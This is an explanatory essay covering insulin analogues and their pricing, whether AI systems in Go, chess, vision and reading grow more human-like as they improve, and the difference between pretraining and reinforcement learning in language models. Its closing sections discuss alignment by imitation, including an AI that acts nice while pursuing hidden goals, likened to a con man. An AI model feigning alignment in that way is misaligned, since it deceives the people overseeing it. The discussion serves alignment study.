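The more pressing problem was that there were not enough animal glands to meet demand. In 1978 chemists turned pig insulin into human insulin by replacing the one amino acid that differed, but this still required pigs. The same year, the American company Genentech made the two chains of human insulin in separate batches of bacteria and then joined them, as *Cell factories for insulin production* describes. Eli Lilly's Humulin, the first commercial insulin from bacteria, won American approval in 1982. It had the same sequence as the insulin the human body makes, and manufacturers could make as much as they needed.

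### Why the natural molecule was not the best drug

A healthy pancreas releases about half of its insulin steadily through the day and night and the other half in bursts at meals. *An overview of insulin therapy for the non‐specialist* (Home, 2025) describes how insulin rises very rapidly after eating, peaks from about 30 minutes, and returns to its background level at around four hours. The pancreas adjusts this release minute by minute as blood sugar changes.

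The pancreas stores insulin in clusters of six molecules held together by zinc. The clusters are stable but inactive, and they break up into single, active molecules once they enter the blood. Manufacturers also add zinc to the vial, so injected human insulin forms the same clusters. But the patient injects it under the skin, where the clusters are too large to pass through the walls of the blood vessels until they break up. This happens slowly, as the surrounding fluid dilutes them. Bolli, Di Marchi and Park (1999), in *Insulin analogues and their potential in the management of diabetes mellitus*, put the necessary dilution at more than a thousandfold.

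Clustering helps the pancreas store insulin, but under the skin it only delays absorption. Injected human insulin therefore peaks after two to four hours and can last for eight. A patient who injects at the table has too little insulin while the meal is raising blood sugar, and too much after absorbing most of the food. In the 1980s doctors advised patients to inject 10–40 minutes before eating, so patients had to know in advance when they would eat.

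### One change to speed insulin up and another to slow it down

The idea for lispro, the first analogue on the market, came from insulin-like growth factor 1 (IGF-I), a human hormone that closely resembles insulin but does not cluster. Near the end of insulin's longer chain, the amino acids proline and lysine are at positions 28 and 29. In IGF-I their order is reversed, and researchers at Lilly made the same swap in insulin. This part of the chain helps hold neighbouring molecules together, so the swap weakens their attachment. Lispro still forms clusters in the vial, which keeps it stable, but they fall apart almost immediately under the skin.

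Howey, Bowsher and colleagues (1994), in *[Lys(B28), Pro(B29)]-human insulin. A rapidly absorbed analogue of human insulin*, injected ten healthy men under the skin with the same dose of lispro and of human insulin. Lispro reached its peak in the blood after 42 minutes and human insulin after 101, and lispro's peak was more than twice as high. The two act identically when injected directly into a vein, so lispro's advantage comes entirely from how it behaves under the skin.

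Patients also need a steady background supply of insulin, which fast insulin can't provide. The older solution was NPH, human insulin mixed with a protein that delays its absorption. NPH peaks after four to six hours and fades after 12–14, so a bedtime dose is strongest in the middle of the night, when the patient isn't eating. Sanofi's glargine, launched in 2000, is human insulin with one amino acid replaced and two added to the end of a chain. It dissolves in the acidic liquid in the vial but only poorly in the body's neutral tissue, so after injection it forms tiny crystals under the skin. These dissolve slowly and release insulin for up to 24 hours without a marked peak.

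The makers of lispro and glargine gave up some structural likeness to human insulin to make the insulin in a patient's blood rise and fall more like a healthy person's. The match is still far from complete. The pancreas releases insulin into a vein that leads straight to the liver, where the concentration is 2.4 to 4 times as high as in the rest of the circulation, and an injection cannot reproduce that difference. The analogues also cannot respond to blood sugar, so an injected dose keeps working whether or not the patient needs it.

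An early analogue, AspB10, showed that changing the molecule could be dangerous. It also had a single altered amino acid and was absorbed quickly, but it stayed attached to the insulin receptor longer than human insulin does and bound more strongly to the receptor for IGF-I, a hormone that promotes growth. High doses caused more mammary tumours in a susceptible strain of rat, and AspB10 never reached the market. Measurements of blood sugar would not have revealed this risk. Developers have since tested how each new analogue binds to both receptors, so they can change how quickly insulin reaches the receptors but have much less freedom to change what it does there.

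### How much patients gained

Trials usually judge insulin by hypoglycaemia and by HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over two to three months. For people with type 2 diabetes, the gains are small. *Short-acting insulin analogues versus regular human insulin for type 2 diabetes mellitus* (Fullerton, Siebenhofer and colleagues, 2018), a Cochrane review, combined ten randomised trials with 2,751 participants. Average HbA1c differed by only 0.03 percentage points between fast analogues and human insulin, and the plausible range included no difference. No trial showed a clear difference in severe hypoglycaemia. All participants knew which insulin they were taking, and no trial was designed to measure long-term complications.

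Long-acting analogues have a better record. Semlitsch, Engler and colleagues (2020), in *(Ultra-)long-acting insulin analogues compared with NPH insulin (human isophane insulin) for adults*, reviewed 24 trials in type 2 diabetes. Glargine and a similar analogue, detemir, lowered HbA1c about as much as NPH did but caused less hypoglycaemia. In *Efficacy and safety of basal insulins in people with type 2 diabetes*, which combined 43 trials, the odds of any hypoglycaemia were 25% lower with standard glargine than with NPH, and 48% lower with one form of a newer analogue, degludec. But serious episodes were rare with any insulin. Semlitsch and colleagues found that about one person in 100 avoided a serious episode by taking detemir instead of NPH. They expect an even smaller benefit in ordinary practice, because the trials used lower blood sugar targets than doctors now recommend for most patients.

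Home offers a convincing explanation for the small gains. An overweight person with type 2 diabetes who injects 50–60 units of insulin a day may still produce another 100–200 units. The pancreas regulates its own output imperfectly, but it releases more when blood sugar rises and less when it falls, which partly makes up for a badly timed injection.

A person with type 1 diabetes has no such protection, so better timing should matter more. Bolli, Di Marchi and Park cite a combined analysis of eight trials with 2,576 participants, in which 3.1% of people had severe hypoglycaemia on lispro and 4.4% on human insulin. Most of the review's authors worked for insulin manufacturers. Independent evidence is less favourable. *Regular human insulins versus rapid-acting insulin analogues in children and adolescents* (Petersen, Faltermeier and colleagues, 2026) covers ten trials with 1,107 young participants,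 in which 3.9% of those on each type of insulin had severe hypoglycaemia. Petersen and colleagues stress that the trials were too small to rule out an important difference.

Poor trial design may also have hidden some of the benefit. Lispro wears off sooner than human insulin, so a patient who switches to it without other changes may run short of insulin before the next meal. Bolli and colleagues argue that many trials switched patients this way, without adjusting their background insulin. When researchers added small doses of NPH to lispro at meals, HbA1c was 0.35 percentage points lower after three months than with human insulin. Patients had to change the rest of their treatment to benefit from lispro, which meant at least seven injections a day until long-acting analogues became available.

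Studies of ordinary practice can follow complications that short trials miss, but they are harder to interpret. *Lower Rate of Cardiovascular Complications in Patients on Bolus Insulin Analogues* used Italian health records to follow 2,286 patients for up to three years. Complications occurred in 31.3% of those on human insulin and 17.1% of those on fast analogues. This raw gap probably overstates the drug's effect, because the two groups already differed significantly when the study began, and a change that barely affects HbA1c would be unlikely to nearly halve complications.

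### Price, patents and market share

By the 1980s the sequence of human insulin was public knowledge. Companies could patent ways of making it, but an altered molecule was a new invention, so they could patent the molecule itself. By the end of 1989 they were claiming families of insulins, defined by the amino acid at a particular position.

Patents helped companies charge far more for analogues than for human insulin. In the United States, Lilly's list price for a vial of lispro rose from $21 in 1996 to about $275 in 2017, while Walmart sold human insulin for about $25. Insurers negotiated large discounts, so the real gap was smaller, but uninsured patients could face the full price. Manufacturing costs cannot explain the price gap. In 2023, under political pressure, Lilly cut the price of its unbranded lispro to $25 a vial, the same as Walmart's human insulin.

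Competition from copies of glargine came slowly. According to Yang and colleagues, the first interchangeable version, which an American pharmacist can supply in place of the original, came in 2020, two decades after Sanofi launched the drug.

Analogues took most of the market in rich countries despite their price. *A nationwide cohort study for comparative vascular safety of long-acting insulin analogue* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) used Taiwan's national insurance records for 2004–2012. It identified 37,651 people with type 2 diabetes who regularly used a long-acting analogue and 11,521 who used the human equivalent, a 77% share for the analogues. *Economic evaluation of insulin glargine compared with human insulin for youth* calls long-acting analogues the de facto standard of care in high-income countries, but their cost keeps them largely out of reach in poorer ones.

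In type 2 diabetes, the analogues' performance alone does not justify such a large share. If an analogue costs $100 a year more per patient and spares one person in 100 a serious episode, a health service pays about $10,000 for each person spared. An early Cochrane review, *Short acting insulin analogues versus regular human insulin*, urged caution about the "vigorous promotion" of these drugs. In ACP's *Rapid-acting analogues do not differ from regular human insulin for mortality* (2019), a commentator saw no reason to avoid the cheaper human insulins in type 2 diabetes. The *Italian guidelines for the treatment of type 2 diabetes* still suggest fast analogues, partly noting that they are already standard care, but the recommendation is weak and based on very low-quality evidence.

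Marketing is also only part of the explanation. Patients can inject a fast analogue as they sit down to eat, which is convenient even if HbA1c stays the same. Home recommends ordinary glargine as a starting point where money is short, but still considers the fast analogues significantly better than human insulin because they are less likely to cause hypoglycaemia early in the night. Where the prices are equal, even a small advantage is reason enough to choose the analogue. But the high prices gave companies a reason to promote analogues to many patients who did not clearly need them.

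### Weekly insulins and the withdrawal of older ones

In 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration approved two background insulins that patients inject once a week, Novo Nordisk's Awiqli in March and Lilly's Onswik on 24 September (Bellini, 2026, *FDA Approves a Second Once-Weekly Basal Insulin*). In October the agency extended Awiqli's approval to children aged ten and over with type 2 diabetes (Steinzor, 2026, *FDA Extends Once-Weekly Insulin to Youth With Type 2 Diabetes*).

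Awiqli and Onswik both depart further from human insulin than lispro does. Awiqli has a fatty side chain that binds it to a protein in the blood, and Onswik joins a modified insulin to part of an antibody. Their main attraction is convenience. Onswik cuts background injections from 365 a year to 52, and in four trials with more than 3,400 adults it lowered HbA1c about as much as daily analogues, as Smith (2026) reports in *FDA Approves Lilly's Once-Weekly Basal Insulin Onswik for Type 2 Diabetes*. But a patient who eats less or falls ill cannot reduce the week's dose after injecting it. People with type 2 diabetes can partly compensate by making less insulin of their own, but people with type 1 cannot, and Onswik is unsuitable for them because it increases their risk of severe hypoglycaemia.

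Some patients are losing access to human insulin. Novo Nordisk scheduled Insulatard, its version of NPH, for withdrawal from Norway on 30 November 2026. Teknisk Ukeblad's *30.000 personer med diabetes må nå bytte behandling* reports that up to 30,000 people had to change treatment. Most could use another type, but some, including pregnant women with diabetes, needed the same kind of insulin. The only other product of that kind was Lilly's Humulin. Its supplier could cover just 10% of Insulatard's users, so the authorities began rationing Humulin in September.

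Companies are dropping analogues too. British patients had to stop using Novo Nordisk's detemir by the end of November, according to *Patient safety alert issued as insulin treatment switching lags behind discontinuation deadline* (Bone, 2026). *Diabète : le laboratoire Novo Nordisk annonce le retrait de 5 médicaments* (Coucke-Haddad, 2026) reports that the company is withdrawing five diabetes medicines in France by the end of the year.

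Jay Iyer, who heads the Access to Medicine Foundation, a Dutch non-profit, says weight-loss drugs now earn companies much more than insulin does. In *Weight-loss drug boom threatens insulin supply, experts warn* (2026), she warns that the consequences could be severe if Sanofi, Lilly or Novo Nordisk left the insulin market. None has announced plans to leave, and Sanofi has begun building a new insulin plant in Frankfurt.

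## Go, chess, vision and reading: likeness to people as programs improve

Researchers measure how well a computer program does a task and how closely it matches people doing the same task. They then check whether programs match people more closely as they get better at the task.

### Go: learning without human games

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs learned partly from human games, and one of them beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that they wanted to do without human games because records of expert play are often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and may limit how good a program can become.

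AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these numbers to explore likely continuations and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the search results more closely, which makes the next search stronger. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to nil. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips, while the older program used 48.

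To compare this method with learning from people, the researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict moves in a database of human games. They then measured how often each network's most probable move matched the professional's move in positions from professional games. The human-trained network matched 54.3% of the time and the self-taught one 49.0%. Yet the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

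A gap of five percentage points is small for two networks with such different training. Some positions have one clearly best move, and any strong player will find it. A larger self-taught network, trained for 40 days, matched professionals' moves 51.3% of the time, so the stronger of the two self-taught networks was also slightly more human-like. AlphaGo Zero evidently did not move steadily away from human play as it improved. But training on human games was still better than self-play for predicting people's moves, even though self-play produced stronger players.

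AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in an unusual order. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things people are taught, only late in training. It also rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that nobody had known.

A Go program could learn from human games and become far better than any person, but still lose most of its games against a program that learned without them. AlphaGo Master, which used the same method as AlphaGo Zero but also human data, beat top professionals 60–0 online. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero then beat Master by 89 games to 11.

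### Chess: likeness as a separate product

Chess programs have been better than the best human players since about 2005. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested whether these programs also play like people. Their measure, move-matching accuracy, is the share of positions from real games in which a program picks the move the human player made. They drew the positions from Lichess, a free chess website, and sorted them by the players' skill. They left out opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made in a rush at the end.

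The researchers tested two strong chess programs, Stockfish and Leela. Stockfish searches huge numbers of continuations, while Leela learns by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. They also built the Maia models, which have the same kind of network as Leela but learned to predict the next move in millions of human games. At their best, versions of Stockfish matched people's moves 35–41% of the time, versions of Leela 26–46%, and the Maia models 51–53%. Each Maia model did best on players close to the skill level it was trained on.

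The strongest version of Leela matched people's moves much better than the weakest. This looks like convergence in behaviour, though Leela almost has to become more human-like as it learns to play sensibly, because it starts from random moves. The effect also may not last as Leela improves. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) tested three versions with widely different ratings in *Maia-2*, and all three matched people's moves about 44% of the time.

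Weakening a chess engine does not make it play more like a person. Chess websites offer easier opponents by limiting how far ahead an engine searches, but the strongest versions of Stockfish were better than most of the weakened ones at predicting the moves of even modest players. A shallow search makes different mistakes from the ones people make. Maia was almost always better than Leela at predicting human moves, including serious blunders.

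Developers therefore had to train for human-likeness directly, and they have kept improving it. Maia-2 averaged 53% in a test where Leela scored 44% and Stockfish 38–40%. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which scored 57.1% on another set of positions, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia and 52.0% for Maia-2. The previous record of 55.9% belonged to Allie, a program that also models how long people think and when they resign (*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, 2024).

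Monroe and colleagues conclude that playing well and playing like a human need not be opposing goals. They used Maia-3's network design to make Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, which would earn it about 64% of the points against the older version. But Maia-3 and the new Leela are separate networks, the first trained on human games and the second on games between engines. The result shows that one design can serve either goal, but not that one program can achieve both.

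Search can make a chess program's moves more or less like people's, depending on how it is used. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia search ahead, which normally makes a chess program stronger, it matched people's moves 5–10 percentage points less often. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) used search to improve the match. His program starts with moves that Maia-3 rates as likely for a human, has Stockfish evaluate them, and learns how closely people's choices follow those evaluations. For players rated above 3000, this raised the match in fast games from 60.1% to 66.1%, because they calculate well enough that an engine helps to predict their moves. The result rests on 105 players, because most games at that level came from engine accounts or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules, and Carlson had to exclude both.

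Human-like chess programs such as Maia exist because some people want them. Players find it dull to lose to an unbeatable engine, and they learn little from moves that only a computer would find. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg expect a similar need wherever people keep working alongside AI, for example in medicine and law. But someone who only wants the best move has no reason to choose Maia over Stockfish.

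### Vision: which parts of a picture matter

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, studied 84 networks that name the object in a photograph. They compared each network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with how closely the parts of a picture it relied on matched those people use.

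The human data came from an online game in which a player marks the parts of a picture that matter most for recognising the object. A partner sees only those parts and tries to name it. Averaging many players' marks gives a map of the picture's most important regions. The researchers made a similar map for each network by calculating how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the network's answer. They measured how well the two maps agreed, on a scale where 100% means a network agrees with people as well as two groups of people agree with each other.

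No network came close, and the most human-like, DenseNet121, scored 38%. As accuracy rose beyond DenseNet121's level, the match with people got worse. ConvNext, the most accurate network at 85.8%, scored 22% for likeness, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Half of the 84 networks matched people no better than a single average map that was the same for every picture and mostly marked the centre. People tended to pick out an animal's face or the useful part of a tool, while networks relied more on the surroundings.

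A second experiment tested how people and networks use these features. Researchers showed 199 people pictures with only some of the important parts visible and gave them about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal. They then compared how quickly accuracy rose for people and for networks as more of the picture was visible. Again, the more accurate networks tended to be less human-like.

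Fel and colleagues offer two explanations for the divergence. The best networks may have become better than people at the task, or they may have learned shortcuts that work only on ImageNet, such as recognising an object from its usual background. If they learned shortcuts, the test partly caused the divergence by rewarding them, and a better test might lead to more human-like networks.

The researchers also found a way to restore the likeness, a "neural harmonizer" that penalizes a network during training whenever its map differs from the human one. It raised one network's likeness from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by 4%. Three other networks also became more human-like without losing accuracy. In Leike's terms, the performance tax was zero or negative. The method still had a development tax, because people had to mark nearly 200,000 pictures, and the researchers could not afford to try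 it on the largest models of the time.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the 2022 finding but does not test newer networks. The evidence therefore supports the trade-off well for the networks of that period but doesn't show whether it holds for the vision models of 2026.

### Reading: when better predictions are less human

People slow down when they read a word they did not expect. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so researchers can test whether people slow down at words with low probabilities. They convert each probability into surprisal, which is its negative logarithm. A word with a probability of one in two has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

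Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, applied this test to 17 models from three families. Their human data came from 181 people who read stories one word at a time and ten people whose eye movements were recorded as they read newspaper editorials. The researchers first predicted reading times from simple facts such as word length, then added a model's surprisal and measured how much the prediction improved.

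In every family, the larger the model, the less it improved the prediction. The larger models were better at predicting the text itself, so here the models became less like people as their performance improved.

The errors suggest that this happens because large models are trained on far more text than any person could read. The larger the model, the more it underestimated how long people would spend on nouns and adjectives, and it made the same kind of mistake with names. Suppose an editorial mentions a minor politician. A small model might give the surname a probability of one in 1,000, or about 10 bits of surprisal. A large model whose training text included the name many times might give it one in four, or 2 bits. Most readers have never heard of the politician and slow down, as the small model's figure would suggest.

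Earlier studies had found that better language models predicted reading times better. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) helps explain the disagreement. Most models of modern size fitted human reading best after training on about two billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With more training, their predictions moved away from human expectations. One of the families in the earlier study had trained on about 180 billion tokens. Both sets of findings can be right because models become more human-like early in training and less so later.

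Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports this pattern. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rejects the explanation that the larger models had already seen the test passages in training. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the finding from reading times to brain scans. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that the models that fit people best make predictions similar to those from simple counts of short word sequences. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), which studies reading in Chinese, suggests that as models grow, their predictions become less human-like, and questions using ever larger models to study how people read.

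*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) raises an important objection. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers normally take its prediction from the last one. The paper examines predictions from the middle layers instead. In larger models, these fitted human data as well as or better than the usual predictions from smaller models. Measures of people's fastest reactions matched earlier layers. If this is right, a large model may form fairly human-like predictions in its middle layers and then refine them into predictions that no person could make.

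But *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) notes that the study chose the best layer separately for each dataset and then measured the fit on the same data. A model with more layers has more chances of a good match by luck, so this method may make large models look more human-like than they are.

### The case for convergence

The strongest case for convergence comes from comparing models' internal representations. A network represents each picture or sentence it processes as a long list of numbers, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. Photographs of dogs and sentences about dogs both come from a world with dogs in it, so a network that learns enough from either should arrive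 at a similar model of that world.

Huh and colleagues measure how alike two networks are by checking whether they represent the same pictures as similar. They don't compare the networks' numbers directly because each network arranges them differently. For a given picture, they list the pictures that each network represents most similarly. If each list has ten pictures and three appear on both, the score is 0.3. They then average the scores over many pictures. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give the vision model pictures from Wikipedia and the language model the captions.

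Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more like one another. Language models that predicted text better also had more in common with vision models. Huh and colleagues think that a network with many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent the world, so capable networks are pushed towards the same one. They also think larger networks are more likely to find it.

Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Measures that compare the overall arrangement of the data are especially prone to this, because the score they give unrelated networks grows with the length of the lists of numbers. Neighbour scores are much less affected. With ten neighbours and 1,001 pictures, two unrelated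 networks would score only 0.01 on average.

A second problem arises when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 24 layers each give 576 pairs, and two with 48 layers give 2,304. The best of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 576.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the data so that captions no longer matched their pictures, then measuring how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared. The same items were still close neighbours in vision and language models, but the distances between them did not match.

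The trend also seems weaker in recent models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that language models no longer come to resemble vision models much more closely as they get stronger. In one example of the remaining difference, given a photograph of a car, the vision model finds another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the neighbour measure.

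Similar representations may not lead to similar reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds that language models of very different sizes represent their inputs in similar ways but reason differently. It also finds that untrained networks are more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), and concludes that much of the similarity comes from their shared design. The second finding calls for some caution because it relies on a measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated by size.

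Other results are more favourable to the hypothesis. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, models trained separately on pictures and text must learn the same representation, apart from a rotation. It also reports that a small text model trained in a different way resembled vision models more closely than a language model 660 times its size did, scoring 0.184 against 0.154. Convergence may therefore depend more on what a model is trained to do than on its size, and predicting the next word seems to be an inefficient way to produce it.

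*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more philosophical objection that two networks might have similar patterns of numbers by coincidence, without representing the same things. Researchers should therefore also study how networks use those patterns. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers found the internal pattern that makes a text-only model more likely to produce a particular word, rotated it to fit a model that describes pictures, and added it to one region of an image. The picture model then described a different object in that region and nowhere else. This is good evidence that the two models use at least some of their shared structure in the same way.

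It is less clear whether people share this structure. Huh and colleagues discuss brains only briefly, citing studies in which networks' internal activity resembles brain activity. They suggest that brains and networks may become alike because both have to make sense of the same world. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), if they are right, whatever brings models closer to one another should also bring them closer to the brain. The evidence for this is mixed. Fel and colleagues cite research in which recent vision networks explained brain activity less well than older, less accurate ones.

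### Which level of likeness each result concerns

These programs now equal or surpass people in output, such as winning a game or naming an object correctly. The comparisons with human players concern behaviour, because they cover choices across many thousands of positions, but they don't show how a program reached its move. Maia predicts people's moves without looking ahead, although Carlson's results suggest that the best players rely heavily on calculation. Maia can therefore behave like human players without sharing their mechanism.

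The reading studies also concern behaviour when they use a model's final predictions, and mechanism when they look at its inner layers. Larger models could therefore be diverging from people in what they predict while their inner layers remain fairly human-like.

The vision study measures behaviour with the timed animal test. Its maps give limited evidence about mechanism, since they show which parts of a picture affect the answer but not how the network uses them. The harmonizer trained networks only to match the human maps, but they also became more human-like in the animal test. In this case, at least, making the mechanism more human-like also changed the behaviour.

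The Platonic Representation Hypothesis concerns mechanism, but most of its evidence comes from comparing models with one another. Huh and colleagues found that more capable vision models were more alike, while Fel and colleagues found that the most accurate ones were less like people. The two studies used different measures, so their results can't be combined with much confidence. But both could be right if vision models are converging on a way of seeing that differs from people's.

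## Language models trained to imitate human text

Large language models predict the text of newspaper editorials better than human readers can, so they are poor at predicting where those readers slow down. Yet pretraining on human text is also the main reason these models write and argue like people. Both effects arise because developers score models in pretraining on how well they predict human text. Reinforcement learning uses a different score, which can make a model less like the people whose text it learned from.

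### What pretraining rewards

A model's pretraining loss is the average surprisal of the words that actually follow, which Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, writes in a form equivalent to this:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(xₜ | all earlier words)

Here T is the number of words in the text, xₜ is the word at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that word. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

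Suppose that at some point in a sentence, 75% of writers continue with "tea" and 25% with "coffee". A model that gives the two words those same probabilities has an average loss of 0.81 bits. A model that gives each word 50% has a loss of 1 bit. A model that gives "tea" 95% and "coffee" 5% has an even higher loss, 1.14 bits, because it is penalized heavily each time the next word is "coffee".

The same holds for any number of words. Let q(w) be the share of writers who continue with the word w, and p(w) the model's probability for it. The average loss splits into two parts:

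average loss = H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. D(q‖p) is the divergence between text and model, the sum of q(w) × log₂(q(w)/p(w)) over all words. It is never negative, because ln z is at most z − 1, so the sum of q × ln(p/q) is at most the sum of p minus the sum of q, which is zero. The divergence equals zero only when p and q agree on every word, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the text.

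A model trained to match human text also learns to match its mistakes. If one writer in ten gets a fact wrong, the model with the lowest loss gives the wrong version a probability of 10%. But the model is matching text by many writers, who together know far more than any one reader. The loss depends only on the model's output, so any internal mechanism that produces the right probabilities does equally well. The model also learns to match any synthetic text in its training data.

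### What reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning, developers give each answer y a reward r(y). In the classic method for language models, they also penalise the model for moving away from its pretrained version. They look for the probabilities π that maximise

expected reward − β × D(π‖π₀)

where π₀ stands for the pretrained probabilities, and β sets how heavily the divergence counts. The divergence here uses natural logarithms. The solution is

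π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β × D(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*.

Suppose a model can approach a problem using a human method, which has a pretrained probability of 0.99 and a reward of 0, or a non-human method, which has a pretrained probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1. At β = 1, the human method has a weight of 0.99 and the non-human method has a weight of 0.01 × e, or about 0.027, so the trained model picks the non-human method about 2.7% of the time. At β = 0.1, the non-human method's weight rises to 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 220, and the model picks it 99.6% of the time. The two methods are equally likely when β is about 0.22.

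Only the difference in reward relative to β matters, so a modest saving in computing can have the same effect as a large gain in accuracy. Suppose both methods give the right answer, but the developer deducts 0.2 from the human method's reward because it uses more computing. The model then picks the non-human method 6.9% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.02. Penalizing computing use can therefore make a model less human-like without anyone intending it.

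The pretrained probability gives some protection. A method that starts with a probability of one in a million would reach only about 2% at β = 0.1 with a reward of 1. In practice, the model might never try the method, so training could not reward it.

OpenAI used a penalty of this kind for InstructGPT, but several later developers have weakened or dropped it. Mistral removed it in *Magistral* (2025) because the model was moving far from its starting point anyway, and the company did not think the penalty justified the computing needed to keep the old model for comparison. ByteDance also left it out of *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models on long reasoning. DeepSeek kept it in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), but found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for subjects such as mathematics. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their current methods, so outsiders cannot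 tell whether they still use this penalty to train their strongest models.

In theory, setting β to zero would lead the model to use only the highest-scoring method. In practice, training starts from the pretrained model, changes it in small steps and stops well before that point. Pretraining therefore still shapes the result without the penalty, but developers have less control over how much.

### Imitation as a way to make AI safe

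In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training from human feedback, examined the simplest form of alignment by imitation. He imagined a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The copycat is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it would not plot to take over the world unless its user would.

Christiano thought he could answer some obvious objections. A person can't be in the AI's situation, but can operate the same machine by remote control. If people are too slow or clumsy to do a task on their own, a person helped by one AI can provide the training examples for another.

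He thought a much bigger problem was that machines and people have different abilities, so a machine usually can't copy a person exactly. Suppose a person takes three seconds to stack some blocks and succeeds 95% of the time. In the other 5% of attempts, the pile collapses after the second block. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. By many natural definitions of imitation, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

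The divergence in the reinforcement-learning penalty punishes a robot that always fails less than one that stacks the blocks slowly but successfully, even though the user wants the second robot. The person fails 5% of the time, so a robot that always fails has a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or about 3. The person never stacks the blocks slowly, so a robot that ever does so has an infinite divergence. Christiano concluded that developers would probably have to fall back on maximising a score, such as a rater's judgement of how well the robot reproduced the intended behaviour. Doing so removes the guarantee that made the copycat attractive.

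Christiano was more hopeful in later remarks about language models. A model might pursue goals because it imitates people who pursue goals, or it might have its own goals and imitate people to achieve them. Christiano thought that existing models plan because they imitate people who plan. It is much easier to get a model to solve a problem by having it imitate a human problem-solver than by making the solution necessary for predicting what someone will write. He counted each stronger model for which this remains true as weak evidence that the second, dangerous kind will arrive later than pessimists expect. One critic replied that a model able to infer human behaviour from how the world works might do so using a planner with its own goals, but the critic could not name a milestone at which this would happen.

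Zack Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a dialogue about a related dispute. Shoggoths are monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and AI researchers use them as an image for whatever lies behind a chatbot's friendly manner. Doomimir, the pessimist, argues that an AI doesn't become nice by predicting nice people, just as you don't get drunk by predicting a conversation in a bar. Simplicia, the optimist, responds that by the same argument, a network trained to predict sums in clock arithmetic wouldn't be doing clock arithmetic. Researchers have looked inside such networks and found that they do the arithmetic by placing the numbers on a circle and working out the answer from the geometry.

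Doomimir replies that arithmetic requires only knowing how to do it, whereas someone predicting drunk people needs to know what they know and is better off sober. Simplicia then says that an AI doesn't have to be nice inside, as long as it keeps acting nice. Doomimir doubts that it will, because a con man may repay $5 in order to borrow more.

They also disagree about an agent that learned to collect a coin at the right end of a video game level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still went right. Simplicia points out that moving the coin in a couple of percent of training levels is enough to fix this. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted that failure, as developers would need to with a system powerful enough to cause a disaster.

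The bar analogy is too weak for Doomimir's argument, since the arithmetic networks did learn to do the arithmetic they were predicting. But his question about the coin is fair, because Simplicia's remedy works only once someone knows which situation the training left out, and alignment by imitation is supposed to cover situations that nobody thought of.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues propose a persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In this model, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so a developer who wants to predict an example's effect should ask what sort of character would respond that way.

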